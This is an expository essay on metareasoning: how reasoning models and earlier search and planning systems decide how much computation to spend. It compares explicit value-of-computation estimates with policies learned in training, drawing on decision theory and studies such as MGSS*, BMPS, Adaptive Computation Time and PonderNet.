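# Explicit and amortized metareasoning in networks that budget their own computation

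## The problem of deciding how long to compute

A conventional neural network performs the same amount of computation on every input. An image classifier with fifty layers uses all fifty on every photograph, whether it shows an apple on a white table or a blurred street at night. Other networks vary the amount. The most widely used are reasoning models, which are language models that write out text, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. They write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token takes another pass through the network, so the length of the trace is a fair measure of the computation spent.

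Learned budgeting is training that leads a network to choose how much computation to use on each input. According to decision theory, it should keep computing when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a network has to estimate that gain and cost itself to choose well. Training might already have built the trade-off into the network, or a much cruder signal, such as how hard the problem looks, might work nearly as well.

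### Why a fixed budget fails

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured how the best reasoning length varies with problem difficulty. They ran two open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at fixed budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, they appended the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when the budget ran out, they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning trace. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty, the best budget was 1,000 tokens at Level 1 and 7,500 at Level 5. A uniform budget of 4,000 tokens would be four times the best budget for Level 1 problems and just over half the best budget for Level 5.

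Too much computation may also make answers worse. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B answered 28.2% correctly at 500 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. Past about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had rechecked the boundary cases and changed its answer to 198.

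The evidence that longer computation reduces accuracy is weaker than the evidence that problems need different amounts of it. Zhou and colleagues report the final drop in accuracy as statistically significant, but it is only about half a problem out of 60, and forcing a model to continue after "Wait" may cause errors it would not otherwise make. They also found a similar decline among traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without being forced, but harder problems draw longer traces, so difficulty explains some of that decline. The gap between Level 1 and Level 5 is stronger evidence, and it is enough to rule out using one budget for every problem.

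### How current models set their own length

A system can choose how long to compute at different points. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes caps that developers set before generation, routing that decides beforehand how to handle a question, and early exit, which ends a trace already under way. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) leaves a single choice at the start, whether to reason at length, because its method trains only the token that opens a trace.

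Commercial models leave much of this decision to the network. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, its Claude models evaluate each request and determine whether to think and how much. Developers cannot set a token budget for thinking, but they can cap the total output and choose an effort level from "low" to "max", which Anthropic calls soft guidance. At "low" the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at "high", the default, it almost always thinks. OpenAI offers similar levels and says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks and may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

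These guides describe behaviour for customers and are poor evidence about the mechanism behind it. Anthropic's wording, for instance, does not separate how complex the input is from whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. The two often agree, but they differ on a complex question that no amount of thought will settle. A network responding to complexity would keep computing on such a question, while a network responding to expected improvement would stop.

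More is public about how some developers train the effort levels. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes how Thinking Machines trained Inkling, a model whose weights it released in July 2026. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, Thinking Machines wrote the desired effort level into the instructions for each sample and adjusted the penalty for each generated token. The exact reward is not public, but Raschka's reconstruction pairs low effort with a high penalty per token and high effort with a low one. DeepSeek likewise gave each of V4's reasoning modes its own length penalty.

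A network that chooses how long to compute may choose badly. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tend to produce long traces for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both failures in a tool-using AI agent. The cases it classified as over-reasoning took more time, tokens and tool calls without a proportional gain, while under-reasoning was associated with wrong or incomplete answers. Calling either one a mistake requires a standard for how long the model should have reasoned.

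### The value of computation

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* contains an informal version of the standard. It advises developers who use one of the company's smaller models to start at medium effort and raise it if the better quality is worth the added time and tokens. The developer makes this comparison once for a whole application, whereas the theory applies it to every step of every problem.

A metalevel decision is a choice about computation, rather than about the answer or action that the computation serves. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) models these decisions as follows. The system has a belief state *b*, which encodes what it currently considers likely. It can run one of several computations *c*, each of which changes the belief state and reduces the total reward, or it can take a special action, stop, and give the answer that looks best in its current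 state. The price of computation, λ, is the reward lost per unit of computation. For a reasoning model, the natural unit is one token.

Let U(*b*) stand for the expected reward of stopping in state *b*. If the system will stop right after computation *c*, the value of computation (VOC) is

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[U(*b′*)] − U(*b*) − cost(*c*)

where *b′* is the belief state after the computation and E is the average over the forms that *b′* might take. In words, VOC is the expected improvement in the final result minus the cost of getting it. The definition goes back to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's theory of rational metareasoning. Stopping has a value of zero, since it changes nothing and costs nothing, so the system should stop when every further computation is worth less than that.

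Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model has a draft answer with a 0.60 probability of being right, and one more reasoning step would use 200 tokens and raise the expected probability to 0.65. If each token reduces the reward by λ = 0.0001, the step has a net value of 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the model should continue. If λ = 0.0003, the net value is 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so the model should stop. The net value is zero at λ = 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The decision changes only because λ does, since the problem is equally hard and the model equally confident in both cases.

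The extra 0.05 comes from the chance that the step changes the answer. Suppose the only possible answers are A, with probability 0.60, and B, with probability 0.40, and the step is a check on the work. Three times in four, the check supports A and raises its probability to two thirds. One time in four, it lowers A to 0.40 and raises B to 0.60, and the model switches to B. The expected probability of being right is then 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.65. If the check were too weak ever to change the answer, the expected probability would stay at 0.60. Under these assumptions, a computation has value only if it might change what the system does, so the next step can be worth nothing even when the model is quite unsure of its answer.

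Applying the formula to one step at a time can also make the model stop too soon. Suppose that, at the higher λ of 0.0003, a second step of 200 tokens would finish a proof that the first step only begins, so that the two together bring the probability to 0.75. Together they gain 0.15 and cost 0.12, so the pair is worth +0.03, even though the first step alone is worth −0.01. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager preparing for a tornado. One simulation of the damage to a city may not be enough to rule out an evacuation, while two or more might. They therefore define VOC as the expected improvement from performing *c* and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation performed. The complete rule is to stop when no computation or sequence of computations has positive value. Where each step gains less than the one before, looking one step ahead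 gives the same result. In the original example, no computation after the 200-token step is worthwhile, so the model should still stop at the higher λ.

On real accuracy curves, the best stopping point depends heavily on the penalty for computation. Zhou and colleagues scored each token budget by accuracy minus a penalty for length. With no penalty, the best budget on the AIME problems was 12,000 tokens, where accuracy peaked. With a penalty equivalent to about 0.00006 per token, the best budget fell to about 2,000 tokens.

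### Three ways to make the choice

The theory defines the right choice but does not specify how a network makes it. At least three mechanisms could produce the choice in the 200-token example.

Explicit metareasoning means estimating the VOC of each available option at run time and choosing by comparing the estimates. A network that does this would have internal quantities corresponding to the 0.60, the 0.65, the length of the step and the price. At the lower price, it would estimate a VOC of +0.03 and continue. If the price rose to 0.0003 and the network were given the new price, the same arithmetic would yield −0.01, and the network would stop computing without needing further training.

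With amortized metareasoning, the weighing of benefit against computation happens during training, and the running network maps its state directly to a budgeting choice. That state can include the wording of the question, the draft answer, a step that does not yet follow, and an effort level in the instructions. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to train such a model. The model writes four traces for each question, and each trace is scored by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. The model is then trained to imitate the traces that score above the average for their question. The score is modelled on VOC, but the training procedure computes it, and the finished model need not. In the example, a model trained this way would continue at λ = 0.0001 because continuing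 was worthwhile in similar states during training, and it need not represent the 0.65 anywhere. At λ = 0.0003, a model trained only on the lower value would continue and lose 0.01, while one trained on several values of λ, with a signal for each as in Inkling's effort levels, could have learned to stop.

The simplest mechanism is a rule based on one cue. A confidence threshold, for example, stops computation once the estimated probability that the current answer is right passes a fixed level. If the threshold is 0.62, the model in the example continues, because its estimate is 0.60. Continuing is right at the lower price but wrong at the higher one, and the rule will keep making that mistake until someone lowers the threshold. A rule could also use a difficulty cue, a feature that correlates with how hard the problem is. It might allot 1,000 tokens to problems that look like this one and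 end the trace when they run out. *DyCon* (2026) controls reasoning with an estimate of difficulty that it revises as the trace unfolds.

A network that compares values, one that follows a learned policy and one that responds to a cue can all behave the same way on familiar problems. When the penalty for computation is fixed, comparing values leads to a particular choice in each state, and a policy with enough training could reproduce those choices without making the comparisons. A cue works just as well wherever it rises and falls with the value of continuing. On ordinary mathematics problems it often will, because the hard ones tend to be those where the draft answer is shaky and more work helps. De Sabbata and colleagues split their test questions by whether the untrained model could answer them without a reasoning trace. After training, one model's traces were up to 50.3% shorter on the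 easy questions than on the hard ones. They take this as a sign that the model recognises when detailed reasoning is necessary. They may be right, but a network that had only learned to write less when a question looked easy would show the same pattern. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers would have to examine the network's internal activations or test cases where the mechanisms would lead to different behaviour, such as a new penalty or a hard problem on which more work is useless.

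Whether budgeting computation well requires explicit metareasoning matters to people who want AI systems without goals of their own. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, for example, propose Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing ends in the world. Computation is expensive, so developers of such a system would have good reason to train it to budget. If budgeting well requires explicit metareasoning, that training would tend to produce a utility-guided controller, a component that chooses among options at run time by comparing their expected utility. The designers would then have put a small goal-directed part inside a system that was supposed to have none, and they would need to know what its utility covers and whether it influences anything besides the length of a trace. If an amortized policy or a rule based on one cue is enough, efficient budgeting alone gives no reason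 to think the system contains such a part.

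## The view that good budgeting compares estimated values

The case for explicit metareasoning starts from the idea that a computation is an action. Like a move in a game, it takes time or energy and affects what the agent does next. If an agent should choose its moves by expected utility, it has the same reason to choose its computations that way.

The idea predates neural networks that budget their computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that J. E. Matheson noted in 1968 that decision theory could be used to choose what to compute, and that the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess programs. Good later introduced the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally before they act. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov, Eric Horvitz and colleagues,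 cites Horvitz's work from the late 1980s, which used the expected value of computation to guide probabilistic inference in urgent decisions.

Someone who thinks a trained policy is enough can accept all of this as a standard for good budgeting. The explicit view adds that the agent should make the comparison itself, at run time. The best reason is generality. Unlike an agent with a fixed schedule, such as always searching six moves ahead, an agent that can estimate both the benefit of a computation and the value of the resources it would use can compare the two in situations absent from training, including ones where those resources are worth more or less than before.

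### Search steps as decisions

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the argument into a working program, MGSS*, described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). They treated the steps of a game-tree search as decisions "in the same sense as actions in the world". A game-tree search explores sequences of moves and replies and scores the positions they lead to. The standard method, alpha-beta search, goes to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. MGSS* instead estimates the net value of expanding each position at the edge of the tree, expands the one with the highest value, and repeats. When no expansion has positive value, it plays the move that looks best.

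Like any computation, an expansion is valuable only if it might change the choice. Suppose the best move so far has a score of 10 and a rival has a score of 8. Expanding a position below the rival has a one-in-four chance of raising the rival's score to 14 and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 6. In the first case, the program switches moves and gains 4 points. In the second, it keeps its original move and gains nothing. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, so the program should expand the position if the time costs less than that. For any move other than the current best, the general formula is

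expected benefit = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x above α

where α is the score of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's score after the expansion. MGSS* based its probabilities on statistics that the researchers had gathered for Othello.

Russell and Wefald report that MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta at Othello while expanding significantly fewer positions, even though both programs scored positions in the same way. Russell (2013), *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a 1990 paper put online in 2013, gives figures for MGSS2, an improved version that generates the moves from a position one at a time instead of all at once. Against alpha-beta at depth 2, MGSS2 won 8 games and lost 8, using 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. At depth 6, it won 6 games and lost 2, using 76,371 positions, about a sixtieth of its opponent's 4,640,323.

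Eight games are too few to establish that MGSS2 was the better player at depth 6, and Russell calls the results preliminary. He also adjusted how heavily the program penalized the use of time against each opponent so that it would play at least as well. The saving in positions is far too large to be due to chance, but it overstates the saving in time because a count of positions leaves out the work of deciding what to expand next. Alpha-beta does very little of this work, while MGSS2 has to calculate the value of each expansion.

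### The single-step assumption

MGSS* estimated the value of each expansion as if it would be the last before the move. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption and showed in the same paper that it is untenable in general.

The single-step assumption fails because some computations, like the two steps of the proof described earlier, are useful only in combination. In a starker case, each of two steps subtracts 0.02 from the reward. The first gains nothing alone, because no result it could produce would change the answer, but the two together raise the expected reward by 0.30 before these deductions. Under the single-step assumption, the first step has a value of 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, so the agent stops, even though the true value of starting is 0.30 − 0.04 = +0.26. The agent therefore never reaches the second step, which would have had an estimated value of 0.30 − 0.02 = +0.28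 once the first was done.

Researchers call a rule that relies on the single-step assumption myopic. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule continues, the optimal policy does too, so the rule's only possible error is stopping too soon. They also proved that the rule is right to stop when it would also stop in every state that further computation could reach. The two-step example doesn't meet this condition because the rule would continue if it reached the second step.

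The error can be large. Hay and colleagues simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, where the agent could sample any option before choosing but incurred a penalty for each sample. As the penalty shrank, a good policy should have sampled more and chosen better. The myopic rule's performance levelled off because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice.

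### Planning a sequence of computations

The obvious remedy is to evaluate whole sequences of computations, as the full definition of VOC requires. Callaway and colleagues model metalevel decisions using belief states, computations and a stop action. Together these form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. The optimal policy chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, net of costs, over the current step and all later ones. In the example above, it would take the first step because this total includes the value of the second.

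Hay and colleagues showed that the optimal policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a model has a 0.60 chance of being right, learning the correct answer for certain would be worth 0.40. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, the optimal policy would take at most 20 steps on average.

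A single run has no such limit. In another example, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option using a little computation. After one success and one failure, it is exactly as uncertain as it was at the start. If simulating was worthwhile then, it still is, because the computation already used doesn't change the value of simulating again. An unlucky agent can therefore choose correctly at every step and still use more computation than the decision was worth.

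The best computation also depends on the alternatives. Hay and colleagues describe a choice among three options. A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and C has a known value. Checking the value of A or B reduces the agent's reward by 0.20 each time. If C is worth 0, the agent should check A first, for a net value of 0.05 compared with about 0.01 for checking B first. If C is worth 1, the agent should check B first, for a net value of 0.20 compared with about 0.14 for checking A first. Because A and B are the same in both cases, an agent that scored each check using only the option being checked would get one of them wrong. This supports the explicit view against simple scoring rules, although a trained policy could learn the same switch if its input included all three options.

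Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, so Hay and colleagues proposed the blinkered policy. For each option, it finds the best plan involving any number of computations about that option, while treating the best of the other options as having a fixed value. This avoids the mistake in the two-step example if both steps concern the same option. The policy still ignores the benefit of combining computations about different options, and it requires that a computation about one option give no information about the others. In the 25-option simulation, it did significantly better than every other method they tried.

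Hay and colleagues also tested a related estimate in Pachi, a Go program that chooses moves by simulating thousands of games. The estimate determined which first move to simulate next and when to stop, and the program could save unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move on a 9×9 board, this version won 64% of its games against Pachi with its usual selection rule. They chose the stopping threshold by trying several, so the margin partly reflects tuning.

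### Values that an agent learns

In these programs, researchers derived the formulas for the value of a computation by hand. Russell already doubted that this would work for complex systems and suggested that such systems could learn the value of a computation from how much it had improved past decisions. Callaway and colleagues developed a general method for this called Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS).

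BMPS relies on two bounds. Before costs, a computation is usually worth at least what it would gain if the agent stopped immediately afterwards, and at most what the agent would gain from perfect information. BMPS estimates the VOC as a weighted sum:

VOC ≈ w₁ × VOI₁ + w₂ × VPI + w₃ × VPI_sub − w₄ × cost

VOI₁ is the gain from running one computation and then stopping. VPI is the gain from perfect information, and VPI_sub is the gain from perfect information about only the facts that the computation bears on. The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, which allows for the cost of later computations. Training tries different weights and keeps those that earn the most reward after costs. At run time, the agent estimates the value of each available computation and runs the one with the highest estimate, or stops if no estimate is positive.

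In the two-step example, VOI₁ is 0. Suppose perfect information would gain 0.40 and training has produced weights of 0.5 for VOI₁, 0.5 for VPI and 2 for cost, with VPI_sub left out. The estimate for the first step is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.02 = +0.16, so the agent continues. The true value is +0.26, but only the sign matters when the agent is just choosing whether to continue or stop.

BMPS is both learned and explicit, because its value estimates come from training and it compares them when it runs. The fact that a reasoning model learned to budget in training is therefore no evidence that it chooses without comparing values.

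Callaway and colleagues tested BMPS on three kinds of simulated problem:

- **When to stop.** The agent predicts which of two outcomes will occur, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, and can first buy up to 29 pieces of evidence. BMPS performed at most 5.19% worse than the optimal policy and 20.3% better than the myopic rule on average.
- **What to think about.** The agent chooses among two to five options and can pay to simulate any of them. BMPS earned an average of 0.6535, compared with 0.6596 for the optimal policy, 0.6559 for the blinkered policy and 0.60 for the myopic rule.
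- **How to plan.** The agent chooses a route through a branching tree and can pay to uncover the reward at each point. On the two smallest sizes of tree, where they could compute the optimal policy, BMPS achieved 98.4% of its score. Across all sizes, it earned 0.392 per move, compared with 0.368 for an extension of the blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic rule.

These results show that a few learned weights can correct most of the myopic rule's error, but not that comparing values works better than a policy that skips the comparison. On the second problem, Callaway and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that predicts the long-run reward of each action. It scored only 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice episodes. Because a DQN also chooses by comparing estimated values, its low score is evidence for building in the information-value quantities, not for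 the comparison itself. BMPS also started with an exact model of how each computation would change its beliefs, which nobody has for a reasoning model.

The learned weights may also suit only the computation cost they were learned at. On the stopping problem, Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact VOC and found the weights that fit it best. When each computation cost 0.001, the best fit relied mostly on the value of perfect information and multiplied the cost by 4.5. At a cost of 0.1, the best fit was identical to the myopic rule. An agent that compares values explicitly can therefore still misjudge them when the cost changes.

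### People as an example

The idea behind BMPS came from research on human thinking. Callaway and colleagues compare Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat him 3.5–2.5. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions per second, and Kasparov played almost as well while evaluating about three per second. The researchers attribute this efficiency to people being very selective about when to think and what to think about.

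Two of the group, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, had earlier described how people choose among mental strategies as a form of rational metareasoning. Callaway and colleagues draw on this and related work to suggest that people learn to predict the value of a mental operation from features of the task, their current beliefs and the operation itself. People can then choose well without calculating the exact VOC, which would be far too much work. If this is right, learning to think efficiently produced explicit metareasoning in human brains.

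The human evidence for this view is not decisive. Kasparov's three positions a second show that he selected well, but not how. Callaway and colleagues also cite findings that people learn at least some of these choices through model-free reinforcement learning, learning from what has worked before without a model of why. Such learning could give a person a predicted value for each strategy, which would support the explicit view, but it could equally produce a habit of thinking hard in certain situations, with no values to compare.

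### The cost of deciding what to compute

The main objection to explicit metareasoning is that comparing values is itself a computation and may take more effort than it saves. Lin and colleagues studied agents that must constantly decide whether to act on their current plan or keep planning while the world changes, such as a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. They proved that finding the optimal way to divide time between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than finding the plan itself, which means the extra work is bounded by some fixed power of the original work.

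Lin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical". Metareasoning takes an appreciable amount of time, so the agent must also decide how to divide its time between metareasoning and planning. That decision is another metareasoning problem, one level up, and solving it raises another, without end. Their proof also sets up the metareasoning problem by running the planner until it finishes and recording every state it passes through. By then the agent has its plan and nothing left to decide. A reasoning model would be in the same position if it generated another 200 tokens to find out how they would change its answer. Without such a record, the agent would have to learn how its planner behaves, which makes the problem even harder.

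The regress is a strong argument against exact metareasoning, but the explicit view does not require exactness. An estimate is useful if it takes little computation and usually leads to the right choice. The regress ends wherever the agent applies a fixed procedure without first evaluating whether it is worth running, as BMPS does with its weighted sum.

Callaway and colleagues tested whether such an estimate could improve decisions enough to justify the time it takes. In their tornado scenario, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits badly. Each simulation of the damage to one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. BMPS took only 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation. Even when they counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, BMPS had time for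 at most one fewer simulation, and its evacuation decisions were better than those made by dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. They then made the simulations unrealistically fast, so that the time spent choosing mattered more. BMPS often still did better with half as many simulations, but it was no longer worthwhile when running a simulation took much less time than choosing one.

Dividing simulations evenly is a weak baseline, so the test provides little evidence about whether a trained habit could have done as well. It does show that the overhead of estimating values can be trivial when each computation is large. The same may well be true for reasoning models, since an estimate produced during a single pass through the network would take little computation compared with the hundreds of tokens it might save.

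Lin and colleagues had more mixed results with an approximation that looked one planning step ahead and assumed that the next step would improve the estimated value of an action by no more than the last one had. They tested it in simulated grid worlds where wind pushed the agent around. In the simplest world, it beat every alternative, including rules they had tuned, at every penalty for thinking they tested. In a harder one, where the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it was thinking, the approximation made only small gains. There, planning for one to three steps at the start and then acting was close to optimal. Looking several steps ahead, which should have helped, made performance worse because the errors in each prediction fed into the next. The single-step assumption is false in general, but an agent with a poor model of its own thinking may do better with it.

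More accurate estimates can also take too much computation to be worthwhile. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024) trained a DQN to decide when a planner should stop and act in two simulated tasks, collecting undersea treasure and driving round a racetrack. The network's inputs, which took little computation to obtain, were some statistics on the planner's progress, a few facts about the problem, and the penalty for thinking. They compared it with a version that accurately evaluated the current plan before every decision. In the treasure task, the evaluations raised the penalty for thinking by roughly 50% to 100%, and that version learned to stop very early every time. The original network did significantly better in both tasks, on 1,000 problems it had not seen in training. On the racetrack, it did almost as well without the statistics on the planner's progress.

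Budd and colleagues' network still fits the definition of explicit metareasoning, because it estimates the eventual cost of planning further and of acting now, then chooses the option with the lower estimate. But nearly all the computation behind those estimates happened during training, and the comparison is only a small final step at run time. Defenders of the explicit view have to explain why a network would keep that step when it could learn to output the choice directly.

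## The view that a trained policy needs no values when it runs

An agent's designers can compare values before the agent runs and give it only the result, a process computer scientists called compilation. Russell (1989), in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, arranged the knowledge an agent can use on a scale from fully declarative to fully compiled, and described methods for turning it into more efficient forms that lead to approximately the same behaviour. In Furcy's (1999) outline of a later chapter by Russell and Wefald, an uncompiled agent applies decision theory to what it knows each time it chooses. The most compiled agent matches the conditions of its rules directly against its sensor readings, so utilities can influence a rule without appearing in it.

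The same idea applies to decisions about computation. The National Science Foundation (1989) funded a project at Berkeley on agents that use decision theory to choose their computations. According to the grant abstract, metalevel reasoning often takes a lot of computation, and an agent can amortize that computation over future problems only if it has some way to compile the results. Training could compile them for a budgeting network.

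### Working out the choice in advance

In *The Compilation of Decision Models*, Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz calculated when compiling is worthwhile. Their agent must decide whether to act on a hypothesis, such as a patient being ill. It can combine all the evidence into a probability when the case arrives, and act if the probability passes a threshold. Or its designers can select some of the evidence, work out the best action for every combination of findings in advance, and store those actions in a table.

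The threshold is the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. Suppose treating an ill patient gains 9 and treating a healthy one loses 1. The threshold is then 1/(9 + 1) = 0.10, and a table for two symptoms might look like this:

| Symptoms present | Probability of illness | Stored action |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.39 | Treat |
| First only | 0.095 | Do not treat |
| Second only | 0.073 | Do not treat |
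| Neither | 0.013 | Do not treat |

The finished program keeps only the symptoms and the actions. The designers needed the probabilities, the 9, the 1 and the threshold to fill in the last column, but the program doesn't use them. Nothing in it shows that a patient with only the first symptom nearly qualified for treatment and a patient with neither symptom did not. If a safer drug halved the harm of needless treatment, the threshold would fall to about 0.053, and the two middle rows would be wrong until someone rebuilt the table.

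Compiling saves time but uses more memory and reduces accuracy. The program cannot use findings the designers left out, and each finding they include doubles the size of the table. Heckerman and colleagues estimated the loss for several assumed distributions of evidence. When a few strong findings carried most of the information, a table using about 16 of them lost less than 1% of the expected value. When the evidence was weak, keeping the loss to 1% required about 50 findings, and therefore a table with 2⁵⁰ (roughly a million billion) entries.

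A neural network avoids that growth because it does not store a separate entry for each state. Training fits a single function to the states it encounters, and that function also gives answers for new states, though not always the right ones. In a budgeting network, the findings are whatever the network can detect in the question and the trace so far, and the action is to continue or stop.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argue that an agent can be rational even if it never weighs anything. They evaluate the agent's program instead of its individual computations. Good's Type II rationality requires the best computations for each decision, but finding them takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Bounded optimality requires the program that performs best on the available hardware in the environment where it will run. What an agent does matters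 first, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". Designers can search for the best program before it runs, which also ends the regress of reasoning about reasoning.

The best program may still contain some explicit metareasoning. Ogasawara and Russell's *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures* (1993) gave an underwater vehicle four ways of choosing actions, each using different kinds of knowledge. The vehicle still calculated the value of further planning and compared it with the utility of carrying out its default plan. Horvitz's *Rational Metareasoning and Compilation for Optimizing Decisions under Bounded Resources* (1989) also recommended combining deliberation with precomputed actions. Both papers used compilation alongside metareasoning, so the claim that a trained policy is enough by itself is stronger than theirs.

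### Networks that learn when to halt

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to set their own number of steps. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, and Graves added a halting unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is an average over the steps, weighted by the halting outputs, with the last step receiving whatever weight remains. Training minimizes

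prediction error + λ × ponder cost

where the ponder cost is the number of steps plus that remaining weight.

The comparison of cost and benefit takes place during training. If the halting output at an early step rises slightly, some weight moves from the last step's result to that step's result. In Graves's equations, the effect on the total loss is the resulting change in prediction error minus λ. Suppose the shift increases the error at a rate of 0.005. If λ is 0.01, the total loss falls, so training makes the network more likely to halt early in similar states. If λ is 0.001, the total loss rises and training does the opposite. This calculation requires the correct answer and the results of later steps, but when the network decides whether to halt, it has only the output of the halting unit.

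Graves tested the method on parity, the task of determining whether a list contains an odd number of ones. A network without the halting unit got almost 40% of the lists wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. With the unit and λ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%. The results were quite sensitive to λ, which Graves had to choose by hand. Because λ was part of the loss and not an input, each new value required retraining the network.

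*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) dropped the explicit penalty on computation. After each step, the network outputs a probability of halting, and at test time it halts at random with that probability. Training minimizes the expected prediction error plus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's distribution of halting times departs from a reference distribution. The reference has the same chance of halting at every step. This sets an average number of steps, but the network can depart from it for a large enough gain in accuracy.

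On parity, a network with a reference average of 10 steps settled at about 3. In a harder test, Banino and colleagues trained on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested on lists with 49 to 96. The network increased its computation to about 5 steps and was almost perfectly accurate, while Graves's method did no better than chance. The network had therefore learned something that carried over to longer problems, but not necessarily a way to estimate value. Parity has a natural end point, and a network that continues until it has processed every entry will take longer on longer lists.

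*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017) studied a task with no such end point. The agent fires a spaceship's thrusters once and has to reach a target 11 time steps later, despite the gravity of up to five planets. One network proposes a burn, and a simulation model predicts where it would take the ship. A third network, the manager, then decides whether to carry out the latest proposal or run another simulation. If several models are available, it also chooses which one to use. Hamrick and colleagues trained the manager by reinforcement learning to minimize the error at the target plus a penalty for each simulation.

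In scenes with one or two planets, agents that used an accurate model gained little after two or three simulations, but with four or five planets they needed at least five to eight. Hamrick and colleagues report that, with an accurate model, the manager's average number of simulations fell as the penalty per simulation rose, and stayed close to the best fixed number at each penalty they tried. The manager outputs the probability of each choice, not its predicted value, so this is good evidence that a trained policy can budget well without outputting value estimates. It is weaker evidence that the policy computes none internally, because the manager receives the results of earlier simulations and its hidden layers could use them to estimate the value of another. Like Graves's networks, the manager did not receive the penalty as an input.

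The same design now works with language models. In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) attached a controller with at most a million parameters to models whose weights they left unchanged. The controller reads the model's internal state and outputs the probability of continuing. While this probability stays above a threshold, the system shifts the internal state in a direction associated with step-by-step reasoning and runs the controller again. They trained the controller with a reward that was mainly accuracy minus computation, and compared each attempt with the average for its group, so they needed no separate network to predict values.

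On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the controller raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 85% to 87% and reduced its average answer from 452 tokens to 308. The comparison may overstate the controller's benefit, because He and Tang capped every answer at 500 tokens. On MATH-500, every Qwen model that reasoned step by step without the controller averaged exactly 500 tokens, so the cap must have cut their answers short.

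He and Tang also state a theorem that a large enough controller could approximate any continuous continuation value, which is the expected net reward of computing further and stopping at the best later moment. But a controller that could approximate this value might not learn to do so.

### A reward based on the value of computation

If any training method were going to produce explicit metareasoning, one that rewards a model according to the value of its computation would be a good candidate. De Sabbata and colleagues score each reasoning trace *z* for a question *x* with correct answer *y* as

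R = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, with or without the trace. They set γ, which plays the role of the price, to 0.1.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 without a trace. A 10-token trace raises it to 0.80, for a score of ln(0.80/0.20) − 1.0 = 0.39. A 20-token trace raises it to 0.90, for a score of ln(0.90/0.20) − 2.0 = −0.50. The shorter trace scores higher, although the longer one makes the correct answer more likely. Because the benefit is a change in log-probability, 10 extra tokens are worthwhile only if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by at least *e*, about 2.7.

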